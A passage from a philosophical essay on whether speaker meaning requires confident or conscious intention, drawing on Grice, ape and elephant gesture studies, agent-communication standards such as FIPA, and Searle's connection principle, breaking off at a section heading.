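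Lennertz finds two plausible accounts of what you express. You may have an ordinary intention without believing you will carry it out, in which case intention doesn't imply belief. Or you may have a partial intention, which doesn't commit you to going, in which case not every intention involves commitment. He concludes that anyone who thinks intention implies both belief and commitment has to give up one of those claims. This also counts against Grice's lecture, because "I'll probably be going" is one of the things the friend recommends to a man who isn't entitled to speak of intending. The operator is in a weaker position than the Friday shopper, because at 20% she can say only that she may get through on A, not that she probably will. If the shopper has less than a full intention, the operator's attitude to channel A is even further from one.

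Humpty Dumpty may seem to be a problem again if objectives require no confidence, because he could then have the objective that Alice take "glory" to mean a knock-down argument. One could apply Donnellan's weak requirement to objectives, since having little confidence isn't the same as thinking success impossible. But Bennett's question about what someone would have done in other circumstances gives a simpler answer. When Alice says that she doesn't know what he means, Humpty Dumpty answers, "Of course you don't—till I tell you." A speaker who was aiming to be understood would have chosen a different word or explained this one in advance. He wasn't trying to make her understand "glory" when he said it, so he didn't have that objective, regardless of his confidence. By contrast, a trapped miner who taps on a pipe, convinced that everyone has left, taps in a pattern that a listener could recognise.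 If somebody hears him, it seems right to say that he called for help. That favours Ludwig over Donnellan, at least about meaning.

The choice between "intention" and "objective" matters less to an account of speaker meaning than it seemed to in 1971. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, describes speaker meaning as what a speaker "aims to get across", often through the hearer's recognition of that aim. Everyone in the dispute can accept that the woman on the bank aims to get something across. They disagree about whether an aim pursued with so little confidence should be called an intention, and about whether a person's intentions must all fit together.

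### Doubt and experience

None of these conditions concerns consciousness. The strong requirement is that a speaker have a certain belief, and the weak requirement rules out a certain belief. Bratman also requires consistency. People keep their beliefs while asleep or thinking about something else, so a speaker could meet or fail any of these conditions without any conscious thought. Davidson's essay also describes a man who intends to build a squirrel house, although he has never decided to, deliberated about it or reasoned his way to it, and may never act on the intention. Davidson called this pure intending. He tried to explain what such an intention consists in when there is no reasoning or action to point to, and he didn't conclude that it must be an experience.

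Confidence and awareness can also vary separately. In discussing language models, Green suggests that an explicit intention is one a person consciously entertains, perhaps in inner speech or as a mental picture, in contrast to the implicit intentions that govern ordinary walking, eating and speaking. The operator may say to herself "let this one get through" and think it very unlikely. A man crossing his kitchen to the fridge is fully confident that he will reach it and may not be thinking about it. So the fact that someone can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it is no reason to think that something without consciousness can have one. Green and Michel draw a conclusion of that kind from Armstrong's proposal, but they need the further premise that some intentions are bound up with conscious imagery and inner speech in a way that objectives are not.

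## Communicative aims ascribed to animals and computer programs, since 1976

Zoologists and computer scientists who took up the theory of communication in the 1970s and 1980s couldn't assume that their subjects were conscious, as philosophers arguing about a speaker's intentions usually could. People disagree about whether monkeys have experiences, and hardly anyone thought that the programs of the time did. Researchers in both fields still ascribed goals, and sometimes intentions, to their subjects, so they needed ways to do so without appealing to consciousness.

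### Goals without a language

Jonathan Bennett offered an account of goals in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), which developed his earlier remarks about creatures without language. Roughly, an animal has something as a goal if it does whatever it registers will bring that thing about. A cat after a mouse sits still while the mouse is in its hole and runs round the cupboard when the mouse comes out at the back. By "registering" Bennett means taking in information that then guides behaviour, which requires less than belief. He also held that goals explain behaviour only where no single mechanism would explain it. This rules out a moth that reaches the lamp by one fixed reflex and a heat-seeking missile whose turns all come from the same feedback loop. It doesn't rule out the cat, because sitting still and running round cupboards have little in common apart from the mouse. Since the cat has to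 register what its actions will lead to, its goal is close to what Armstrong called an objective.

Bennett then built up from goals to belief, and from belief to communication. He imagined a tribe without a language, one of whose members hisses and ripples its hand like a snake in full view of another. A companion's hissing is poor evidence of a snake, so the onlooker will conclude that there is one nearby only if it thinks the performer is trying to make it believe so. The performer has to aim to produce that belief and rely on the onlooker to recognize this aim. These conditions are most of what Grice required, and Bennett described them without mentioning experience.

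Daniel Dennett gave zoologists a way to say how much of this an animal can manage. In an article of 1983 he discussed vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that Tom, a vervet, sees a leopard and calls, and Sam runs up a tree. Slightly simplified, Dennett's possible explanations of the call are these:

- Fourth order: Tom wants Sam to recognise that Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
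- Third order: Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run up a tree.
- Second order: Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
- First order: Tom wants Sam to run up a tree.
- Zero order: Leopards make Tom anxious in a particular way, and the call is a symptom.

Each "wants", "believe" or "recognise" adds one to the order of intentionality. Grice's account of telling somebody something is at least fourth-order, so an animal or machine could fall well short of it for reasons unrelated to conscious experience.

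Dennett advised zoologists to look for behaviour that only a higher-order explanation would predict. Robert Seyfarth, who studied wild vervets, had told him that a male travelling alone climbs a tree in silence when he meets a leopard. That counts against the zero order, since a symptom of fear should appear whether or not anyone is listening. Dennett also retold a story about a group that was losing a fight over territory until one of its members gave the leopard call. Both sides ran for the trees, though there was no leopard. If the caller did this on purpose, he at least wanted the others to run, but a single anecdote can't rule out that he just made a mistake.

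Dennett holds that an animal has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict what it will do. On this view, Tom can have beliefs and desires whether or not he feels anything when he calls, and the same would be true of the roadside system.

### Half a banana

Most later experiments have concerned the step from zero order to first. An animal that signals to get something should continue until it gets it, trying something else if the first signal fails, and then stop. Tomasello and Call (2019), in *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, describe using this kind of test to identify chimpanzee gestures, looking for acts that one chimpanzee repeated towards another until it got a particular response. They found that one gesture could serve several purposes and several gestures could serve the same one. This flexibility also helps to meet Bennett's condition, because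 a single reflex wouldn't produce it.

Leavens, Russell and Hopkins (2005), in *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees*, turned the test into an experiment. They presented 29 chimpanzees with a banana and much less attractive commercial primate chow. A chimpanzee then received the banana, half of it, or the chow. The animals kept communicating, and elaborated their signals, unless they received the whole banana. They evidently wanted that banana, and neither a response from the human nor a different food satisfied them.

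Cartmill and Byrne (2007), in *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension*, adapted the design to test whether an ape's choice of signal depends on how well the human seems to have understood her. They tested six adult females, three at Twycross Zoo in England and three on Jersey, once in each of three conditions, for a total of 18 trials. A keeper sat facing the orangutan with a food she liked (bread or bananas) on one side of him and a food she ignored (leeks or celery) on the other. For 30 seconds he didn't react to anything she did. Then he gave her all of the food she liked, half of it, or the food she ignored, and sat still for another minute. When he gave her half, he hid the rest in his lap or pocket.

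Five of the six orangutans stopped signalling after getting all the food, and the sixth made one attempt to barter. All six carried on after getting half the food or the wrong food (leeks or celery). When they got half, they gestured more and tended to repeat gestures they had already used. When they got leeks or celery, they tended to abandon their earlier gestures and try new ones, often only once each. Cartmill and Byrne compare this to charades, where a good player repeats a mime that has nearly worked and replaces one that has misled everybody.

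The four direct comparisons between half the food and the wrong food gave p-values of 0.03 or 0.04. With six orangutans, an exact two-tailed test of this type can't give a value below about 0.03, even if all six differ in the same direction. So the orangutans were about as consistent as they could have been, but the sample was small.

Byrne told Science News, in *Orangutans hand it to researchers*, that the animals were "reacting to the mental state" of the person with the food. That would make their signalling at least second-order. But an orangutan could behave as these six did without thinking about what the keeper understands, if she wanted the rest of the bread, remembered that there was more, repeated whatever had just brought bread, and otherwise tried something new. She would still need the aim of getting the bread, because an animal that merely repeated rewarded gestures would have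 kept gesturing after receiving all of it, and these didn't. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of a first-order aim and weak evidence of anything higher.

Results from elephants are less clear. In *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication*, Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues (2025) tested 17 semi-captive savannah elephants near Victoria Falls in Zimbabwe. Each elephant first got three apples to show that this was a feeding session. The experimenter then stood between a tray holding three more apples and an empty tray, waited 40 seconds, and delivered all three apples, one apple or the empty tray. Over 51 trials the elephants made 313 gestures of 38 types, from reaching out the trunk to throwing sand. They almost entirely stopped when the experimenter left, and only one elephant gestured to nobody, once.

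As the researchers had predicted, the elephants persisted more after one apple than after all three, but they persisted no more after the empty tray than after all three. They used new gestures more often after the empty tray than after all three apples, but not detectably more often than after one apple. The study therefore did not find the difference between two kinds of failure that Cartmill and Byrne had found.

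Eleuteri and colleagues suggest that the elephants took the empty tray as a refusal, because their handlers often tell them to stop begging. They also suggest that elephants who had eaten every apple on offer kept gesturing because they could smell more in storage, around 50 metres away. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after the results contradicted their predictions. The trials don't show whether an elephant stopped asking because it thought asking was useless or because it had lost interest.

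The best recent evidence for something above the first order comes from bonobos. In a study published in 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye had someone hide a treat under one of several cups while a human partner either watched or couldn't see. The bonobo got the treat if the partner found it. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner hadn't seen the hiding place, as one would expect of animals that want their partner to know where the food is. But the study tested only three bonobos, all very used to people, and they may have learned to point whenever something blocked a human's view.

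### What the criteria leave out

According to *Inferential Communication*, a review of models of animal communication, one of the first thorough treatments of intentional communication in primates required the signaller to be "aware" that her signal would transmit information, and to expect the recipient to be aware of it too. Later researchers took their criteria from studies of infants instead. They check whether the signaller monitors the recipient's attention, looks back and forth between the recipient and the thing she wants, persists, and elaborates. An unconscious signaller that did all this would meet these criteria. Awareness is very hard to test, which is a good reason to leave it out of an experiment but doesn't show that communication is possible without it.

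In *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, Townsend, Koski, Byrne and colleagues (2016) proposed one framework for all species and all kinds of signal. In outline, the signaller must have a goal and voluntarily direct a signal at a recipient to achieve it, and the signal must change the recipient's behaviour in a way that helps. Townsend and colleagues thought researchers had held up progress by assuming that voluntary signalling requires thoughts about other minds, and dropping this assumption let them treat calls like gestures. Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, had already shown wild chimpanzees a model python and found that two of their three alarm call types met standards used for gestures. The chimpanzees gave these calls when friends arrived, watched their audience while calling, and stopped only once the others were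 safe.

The framework requires so little that it may count too many things as communication. An angler, for example, has a goal, directs a lure at a fish, and gets the fish to do what he wants. In *Exit Ghost?*, a reply to the framework published by Cognition and Culture, Morin says that animals would fare better if they ignored human lures and traps, whereas something in the human brain arguably evolved to be receptive to words. He thinks Grice's approach can explain this receptiveness and the new framework so far can't. Grice would object more simply that the lure, like the handkerchief at the scene of the murder, works only if its target doesn't recognise the intention behind it.

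Richard Moore has tried to show that Grice's analysis requires less than people think. In papers from 2016 onwards he keeps only its first two clauses, the intention to produce a response and the intention that the audience recognise that intention. Moore argues that an ape can satisfy the second clause by addressing her gesture to someone, for instance by catching his eye before she reaches for the food. The response can be an action, so she doesn't need the concept of belief, and she doesn't need to entertain a thought as complex as the fourth-order sentence about Tom and Sam. If he is right, many apes and human infants communicate in Grice's sense.

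Without the third clause, Herod counts as having told Salome that John was dead. Some followers of Grice are willing to accept this. Those who aren't will want to know whether the keeper hands over the bread because he recognises what the orangutan wants or because he has learned that doing so quiets her, and whether his reason makes any difference to her.

Since *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan has explained signals without appealing to intentions. She explains them by their functions, which are the effects that account for their continued use. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of nectar. Bees keep dancing, and others keep flying where the dance directs them, because enough of those flights have found nectar. The dancer does not have to intend that another bee believe anything. Millikan treats ordinary conversation similarly.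 A driver who hears "The bridge is out" normally believes it almost as directly as if he had seen the gap, and considers the speaker's intentions only if something seems wrong.

On this view, the roadside sentence has a function. People keep using such sentences because hearers benefit from believing them, and the engineers installed the loudspeaker to stop cars. Having a function is enough for verbal signalling, but it doesn't settle whether the system has warned anybody. The bees' dance also has a function, and few people would say that a bee asserts anything or issues a warning.

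### Speech acts as steps in a plan

Computer scientists wrote their agents' aims into the code, so they didn't have to infer them from behaviour. In 1979 Philip Cohen and C. Raymond Perrault described speech acts as steps that a program can include in a plan, like moving a block. Each step has preconditions and effects. For example, the precondition for informing someone that the bridge is out is that the speaker believes it, and the effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. A separate step, which they called convincing, then leads the hearer to believe it himself.

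The planner works backwards from its goal. A roadside system built this way would start with the goal that the driver stop. He will stop if he believes that the bridge is out, and he can come to believe it if he thinks the system believes it. The system can make him think so by informing him, which it does by playing the sentence. Cohen and Perrault separate informing from convincing, following the revision Searle had made to Grice's analysis ten years earlier.

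A program like this stores its aims separately from its record of the hearer's beliefs and uses both to choose what to say. In this respect, it met more of Grice's conditions in 1979 than researchers have yet shown any orangutan to meet.

Bennett's way of identifying goals doesn't depend on what a programmer calls the parts of a system. If the system keeps quiet when it has recorded that the driver already knows, and flashes a sign when the loudspeaker is broken, then the data behind this behaviour work as an aim. This matters because the words "believe" and "want" may make a program seem to have aims it lacks. Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that programmers fool themselves in a similar way when they call a piece of code UNDERSTAND, and he suggested calling it G0034 to see whether they were still impressed.

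### Persistent goals

A planner also needs to know when to give up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, published in 1990 a logic for this, which they offered both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Its central idea is the persistent goal. For an agent x and a state of affairs p:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

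In words, x has the goal that p become true later, x believes that p isn't true now, and before x gives up the goal, x will come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be. (The box means "always", so □¬p means that p is false from now on.) An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having done the action knowingly and not by accident.

The woman who shouts "Weir!" has a persistent goal if she keeps shouting until she believes the canoeist has got the message or decides that he never will. She can doubt that she will succeed, because the definition includes only the weak form of the success-belief requirement. The definition also fits Eleuteri and colleagues' explanation that their elephants may have stopped asking for apples because they no longer expected to get any. The definition sets no standard for how good the agent's reasons must be, so a pessimist could repeatedly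 drop persistent goals very early.

Unlike Armstrong's objectives, these goals can't include two outcomes that the agent believes can't both come true. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals are whatever comes true in every possible future she has chosen. The logic also assumes that she chooses at least one future, and only from those compatible with her beliefs. The operator who broadcasts to two convoys knows that the relay can carry only one message, so she believes that they can't both learn about the bridge. If she had each convoy's learning about it as a goal, both would learn about it in every future she had chosen. But no future compatible with her beliefs is like that, so she couldn't have chosen any, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses at least one.

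So in this logic, an agent can't have two goals that she knows to be incompatible. The operator can have the goal that one convoy or the other learn about the bridge, but she can't have both of the more specific goals. Bratman reached the same conclusion about intentions in his case of the man with two video-game targets. Cohen and Levesque were trying to capture the roles that Bratman had given to intentions, so their goals behave like his intentions, although an agent can doubt that she will achieve them. A logic of objectives would need to let an agent pursue p in one set of futures and q in another, even if no future belongs to both sets.

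### One "inform" message

These ideas reached an industrial standard. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was an association of companies and universities that wanted programs from different makers to be able to communicate. Its library defines 22 communicative acts, including "request", "refuse" and "inform". Suppose the monitor at the bridge uses "inform" to send a message to the software in an approaching car:

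```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name bridge-monitor)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name car-17))
  :content "out(bridge)"
  :language Prolog)
```

Call the monitor i, the car's software j, and the proposition that the bridge is out φ. The standard gives "inform" a precondition and an intended result, which it calls the rational effect:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Rational effect: Bⱼφ

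The first part of the precondition is that the monitor believes the bridge is out, which it does because of the flood sensor. The second part is that the monitor must not believe that the car's software already has a view on the matter, whether a settled belief (Bif) or a leaning one way or the other (Uif). The monitor meets this condition because it has no information about the software's view, and it doesn't have to find out. If it had thought the software was unsure about the bridge, it should have sent "confirm" instead. If it had thought the software believed the bridge was open, it should have sent "disconfirm".

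The rational effect is for the car's software to believe that the bridge is out. Under the standard, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends its rational effect, so the monitor intends the software to believe this. When the message arrives, the software may conclude that the monitor believes the bridge is out and wants the software to believe it too. But whether the software adopts the belief depends on how far it trusts the monitor, and the monitor can't assume that it will.

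FIPA's definition clearly includes Grice's first clause, the intention to produce a belief. A more precise version, which FIPA gives "for completeness only", also includes his second: the receiver believes that the sender intends it to recognize the effect the sender is aiming for. The third clause is missing. The car's software can form its belief just by reasoning that the monitor believes the bridge is out and is usually right.

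The definition is stricter than ordinary ideas of informing in two respects. First, it requires sincerity, whereas a person can assert something he doesn't believe. FIPA acknowledges that an agent may have reasons not to be sincere, and leaves such cases out of its specification. Second, an agent that sends "inform" to both convoys must intend both to believe the message. FIPA defines an intention as a kind of persistent goal, in a logic it describes as similar in many respects to Cohen and Levesque's. If goals in FIPA's logic must be consistent, as they must in Cohen and Levesque's, an agent that knows only one message can get through isn't allowed to send both, though a human operator would do so without hesitating.

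FIPA describes conforming programs in terms of belief and intention but does not require them to have anything like a mind. A program's goals can be explicit data, as in Cohen and Perrault's planner, or they can exist only "implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program. The Java program may not represent any aim. The programmer wanted drivers to know about the bridge and wrote code that sends a message when the river rises. The program then has at most a goal, like the missile's, and the only objective is the programmer's.

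### Commitments in place of mental states

FIPA also admits that it hadn't solved the problem of testing whether a program conforms. Munindar Singh had made this a central objection to such standards in 1998. Programs from rival companies interact on a network but can't look inside one another. If "inform" requires the sender to believe what it says, neither the receiver nor anyone settling a dispute between them can check whether the sender followed the rules.

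Singh proposed to define communicative acts by the public commitments they create. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a content. When the monitor informs the car's software that the bridge is out, the monitor is the debtor, the software is the creditor, and the content is that the bridge is out. Anyone with a record of the messages can identify this commitment. If the bridge is open, the monitor is at fault whatever its internal state. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a set of acts by their effects on commitments, with a syntax compatible with FIPA's. Their system draws on Searle's later work on social institutions and specifies who is authorised to do what, and by which conventions, which partially returns to Austin's emphasis on convention.

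This seems right as an engineering proposal, but it doesn't show that speech acts require no intentions, because Singh's complaint is about what outsiders can verify. We can't look inside other people's heads either, and we don't conclude that they intend nothing. It's also unclear who is committed. A roadside monitor has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose, so in practice a driver sent down the wrong road would complain to whoever operates it.

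Current protocols have mostly dropped both approaches. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents advertise what they can do, exchange messages and track tasks through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Its designers describe the agents as opaque to one another, which fits Singh's point about hidden mental states, but the protocol doesn't use commitments instead. A message carries text, files or structured data and a marker for which side sent it, but no field that distinguishes a warning from a request or a report. An agent that receives the sentence "The bridge is out" has to work out its force from the words and the task, much as the hearer of Austin's "It is going to charge" does.

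## Whether an intention can exist without consciousness, the arguments since 1983

Zoologists and programmers found ways to identify aims without asking whether an animal or a program is conscious. A philosopher can accept their methods and still say that a system without consciousness has no real intentions and only behaves as if it did. Someone who says this may be making any of three claims:

- The presence requirement: an intention must be present in the agent's consciousness while she acts on it.
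- The accessibility requirement: an intention must be able to become conscious, even if it never does.
- The dependence claim: an intention has content, and so is an intention to do one thing rather than another, only because there is consciousness somewhere in the agent.

An agent that can never be conscious fails all three tests, so a sceptic about the roadside system needs only one of the claims to be true. Examples of people who act without noticing their intentions can count only against the presence requirement.

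### Intentions that nobody notices

A farmer is standing at his gate, talking on the phone about the price of feed, when a car comes down the lane towards a broken bridge. He shouts "Bridge is out!" and carries on with his call.

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle distinguished two kinds of intention. A prior intention comes before the action, and a person could express it by saying "I'm going to do it". Until the person starts to carry it out, it is what Davidson called a pure intention. An intention in action is part of the action itself, and a person could express it by saying "I'm doing it". A man who suddenly hits someone may truthfully say that he didn't first form an intention to do so, but he still hit the person on purpose. Planned actions also have unplanned parts. For example, a woman who has decided to drive to work changes gear intentionally without having decided to do so.

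The farmer had no prior intention to shout. But he chose words that would be useful to the driver, and he would have shouted again if the car hadn't slowed down, so it's reasonable to say he had an intention in action.

That intention might still have been conscious. Searle thought that acting usually involves an experience of acting, and he cited William James's description of a patient who had no feeling in one arm. The patient closed his eyes and tried to raise the arm while someone held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to see that it hadn't moved. On Searle's reading, the patient had the experience of raising his arm without the movement. But Searle also said an intention in action could occur without any such experience, and compared this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see. So even Searle, who gave consciousness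 a larger role than most philosophers do, did not accept the presence requirement.

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) may seem to require more. Anscombe held that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. A man who writes with his eyes shut can say what he is writing, though he has to look at the page to find out whether it's legible. If we ask someone why he is doing something and he honestly replies that he wasn't aware of doing it, he wasn't doing it intentionally. A person may also know what he is doing under one description and not another. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

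The farmer must therefore be able to say "I'm telling that driver about the bridge" without having to work it out from hearing himself speak. He needn't have been thinking about it at the time. So Anscombe requires something closer to access consciousness than to experience. She didn't require even this of every agent, since she thought a cat stalking a bird has an intention it can't express. Davidson's carbon copier suggests that her condition may also be too strong for people.

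A program that plans its utterances could answer the same question by consulting its plan, without analysing a recording of its own voice. That would not settle whether the program knew what it was doing, because Anscombe was describing agents who plainly know things.

### Speakers who are wrong about what they mean

In *Saying without Knowing What or How*, Unnsteinsson (2017) argues that speakers can be mistaken about their own communicative intentions. He was answering Schiffer's 1992 objection to theories that imply ordinary speakers refer to "modes of presentation", or ways of thinking about an object. Schiffer doubted that people could intend to refer to something they couldn't conceive of. Unnsteinsson replies that this objection assumes speakers know what they intend. In Grice's theory, a speaker's intention determines what she means. Her belief about that intention is a separate state,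 which can be false.

Unnsteinsson imagines a hypnotist telling Beatrix that she is taking her daughter's money box to make a deposit, and that when she meets Abigail she should say she is going to the bank, so that Abigail can join her. Beatrix wakes up and later meets Abigail near a river. Beatrix is carrying the money box and a fishing rod, and the two often go fishing together. She says she is going to the bank, and both women take her to mean the river bank. Unnsteinsson thinks she may well have meant the financial bank, because she is still acting on the intention the hypnotist gave her.

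Beatrix is imaginary, and Unnsteinsson grants that one could instead say a new, conscious intention has replaced the old one. One might decide between the two descriptions by asking Bennett's question about what an agent would have done in other circumstances. If Abigail set off towards the river and Beatrix found herself steering her back into town, the hypnotist's intention would seem to be guiding Beatrix's actions.

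In Unnsteinsson's other example, a man arguing about immigration says, "But the Polish are hard-working." He may intend his listener to infer that some other group isn't, yet sincerely tell himself that he didn't mean that, because he doesn't want to think of himself as a racist.

Unnsteinsson also cites the case of a real patient from Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the patient's brain. Experimenters flashed the word "Walk!" to the right half, and he got up to leave. When they asked where he was going, the left half, which controlled speech, answered that he was going to the house to get a Coke. He gave this false explanation as confidently as anyone gives a true one. The case is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they are acting, but weaker evidence that an intention can exist without experience, because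 the right half may have been conscious of the instruction and unable to say so.

Carruthers draws the stronger conclusion that intentions are never conscious. He thinks people learn about their own intentions by interpreting evidence, much as they learn about other people's, although they have extra evidence in their own case, such as mental images and inner speech. Suppose the farmer had silently said to himself, "I'll warn him." A decision would settle what he was going to do, but this silent sentence leads to a shout only if he also wants to do what he has told himself he will do. Carruthers concludes that the sentence is conscious but isn't the decision, which is unconscious.

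One can resist the last step. Signing a contract also settles something only because other conditions are in place, but the signing still settles it. Perhaps a sentence in inner speech can be a decision in the same way, for someone who reliably sticks to what he tells himself. But if Carruthers is right, the presence requirement implies that nobody has ever intended anything, which would be a good reason to give up the requirement.

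A more radical response is that speech acts don't need intentions at all. Navarro-Reyes (2010), in *Speech Acts, Criteria and Intentions*, points out that people say things like "I wasn't aware that we were voting his proposal!" This is an excuse, which would be out of place if the speaker hadn't voted. Punts are usually made of wood, but a plastic one is still a punt. Similarly, speech acts are usually caused by intentions, but one that isn't is still a speech act.

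The examples don't quite establish this. Voting follows a procedure, so it resembles Strawson's card game, in which following the form can be enough to perform the act, even without the intention. In another example, a speaker says something without paying attention, but he may have had an intention he didn't notice, as the farmer did.

### Searle's connection principle

In an article of 1990 and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle defended the accessibility requirement for mental states in general. He called it the connection principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

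1. Some things really have beliefs, desires and intentions, and others only behave as if they did. A thirsty man wants water, but a dry lawn doesn't, even if we call it thirsty.
2. A real state of this kind presents its object under one aspect and not another.
3. No description of behaviour or of the brain completely captures that aspect.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except events in the brain.
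5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it is able to cause a conscious state that has it.
6. An unconscious mental state must therefore be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle.

Searle called the feature in the second premise "aspectual shape". A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, although whatever satisfies one desire would satisfy the other. Similarly, the farmer meant to tell the driver that the bridge was out, not that a reinforced concrete span had failed, even if that is the same event. According to Searle, an intention the farmer never noticed has this feature because of how he would have thought of the matter if it had come to mind.

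The words "in principle" allow for repression and brain damage, which may prevent a thought from ever coming to mind. Searle wanted to exclude the rules that linguists say people follow unconsciously and could never become aware of. In his view, these rules aren't mental, and the brain just works in a certain way.

Several critics have attacked the fifth step. According to Schröder (1995), the possibility of becoming conscious doesn't preserve a state's aspect the way actually being conscious does. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) adds that if the aspect consists only in a power to cause conscious states, the unconscious state lacks what it needs to explain what people do. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, likewise finds the argument incompatible with unconscious mental states having effects. This seems to me the most serious problem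 for applying the principle to communication. The farmer's intention had to make him say "bridge" rather than something else while his mind was on the price of feed, and an aspect that the intention would have had only later, if he had noticed it, could not have done that.

The third premise is also open to doubt. Kurthen and Linke (1995) object that Searle confuses several senses of "ontology", including what makes a mental state the state it is and its presence in experience. If these differ, a desire could be for water rather than H₂O without anyone experiencing the difference. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces Searle's argument to a "Cartesian" assumption that whatever has a subjective point of view must be conscious.

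Ned Block tried in 1990 to show that the principle excludes nothing. Searle had accepted that people with a blockage, who could never become aware of their desire for water, would still have the desire if they were in the same brain state as someone aware of wanting water. Block then considered the many English speakers who sound the "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If we tell them that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer", which is some evidence that they are following a rule. Block imagined people who are conscious of using this rule and are in the same brain state as we are when we use it. By Searle's reasoning, we have a blockage that they lack, so our rule is accessible to consciousness in principle.

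This is a good argument about grammar, but it may not help the roadside system. We would have to imagine something that has the system's electronic states and also has experiences. Searle would deny that those states could produce any experience, whereas our brains plainly do.

Block also asked whether Searle meant access consciousness or experience. If he meant access consciousness, the principle seems arbitrary, since two states could differ only in which other parts of the mind can use them. If he meant experience, Block wanted to know how he could tell that the deep unconscious rules involve none. Searle answered that access consciousness isn't a sense of "consciousness" at all, and that a man who drives "on automatic pilot" is still dimly conscious of the road, or he would crash. The farmer was presumably conscious of the car in a similar way.

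Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, looked for a plausible version of the principle that conflicted with mainstream cognitive science. They thought it would have to say that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. But a state is a doubt rather than a belief partly because of its effects, and becoming conscious often changes a state's effects. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, but she can't say it until she has found it. It isn't obvious that finding the word is the same mental event as nearly finding it, with consciousness added. If they are different events, the earlier one could never have been conscious, although it was certainly about that word.

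They make a concession that matters more to the question of machines than this argument does. They find it plausible that a creature which has no conscious states, and can't have any, also has no beliefs or intentions. They set the point aside because cognitive scientists study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. A reader can therefore accept all their objections to Searle and still hold that the roadside system intends nothing. They add, however, that Searle never explained why consciousness should make the difference, rather than the humidity or the time of day.

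### Whether content depends on experience

By 2003, philosophers of mind had often treated experience and content as independent, a view that Kriegel (2003) called the Independence Assumption. Ordinary talk gives it some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* observes that we can intelligibly speak of plants and simple artefacts as sensing things without supposing that they feel anything. On the phenomenal intentionality view, mental content comes originally from experience, so such sensing does not amount to real content.

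Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the view in 2002, arguing that thinking has a character of its own, beyond any images or words that go with it. A person who understands a sentence has a different experience from someone who hears the same sounds without understanding them. Someone whose experience had always exactly matched yours, even a brain in a vat, would apparently share many of your thoughts, which suggests that experience is enough for content. Defenders of the view usually argue that experience is also necessary, because nothing else could fix content precisely enough. Whatever causes a person to think of a rabbit also involves a collection of attached rabbit parts, and they say that only experience makes the thought about the rabbit rather than its parts.

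It's hard to see how experience could distinguish a rabbit from its attached parts if causes can't. Saying that the thinker just knows which she means comes close to repeating the question.

Defenders of the dependence claim also have to explain the farmer's unnoticed intention. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici argues that all original content belongs to experiences, and that other content is derived and depends on what a person is disposed to ascribe to himself. Kriegel proposed in 2011 that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. Either account could cover the farmer, who would readily say what he was trying to do. But an interpreter might also assign an intention to the roadside system. If that were enough for the system to have one, intention would require consciousness somewhere in the world, but not in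 the speaker. Defenders therefore have to explain why interpretation gives content only to agents that have experiences.

The main alternatives explain content without experience. According to causal-role theories, a state's content depends on its causes and effects, in combination with the agent's other states. Theories of biological function treat mental states as Millikan treats signals, so that content depends on a state's history. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" (1987) is a problem for theories of biological function. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. The copy talks like the man and presumably has the same feelings, but on those theories its words and thoughts would have no content, because without a history its states have no functions.

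A causal-role theory offers a way to explain aspects. Suppose the roadside system has a record for "bridge 14" from its flood sensor and another for "Mill Lane crossing" from a map. Both records concern the same bridge, but nothing in the system connects them. A driver who asks about bridge 14 gets the response that the bridge is out, while one who asks about the Mill Lane crossing gets the response that no problem has been reported. The system has information about one bridge under two aspects, and the difference affects what it tells people. The answers would still differ if an engineer followed McDermott's advice and renamed the records G0034 and G0035.

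Searle would say that the records mean nothing to the system and that people supply whatever meaning they have. He may be right, but then the argument rests on the dependence claim, that nothing can mean anything to a system without experience, and no longer on aspects. I don't think anyone has yet given a convincing argument for or against the dependence claim. It doesn't depend on the connection principle, since Fodor and Lepore criticise the principle but find something close to the dependence claim plausible.

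### Why unnoticed human intentions don't settle the machine case

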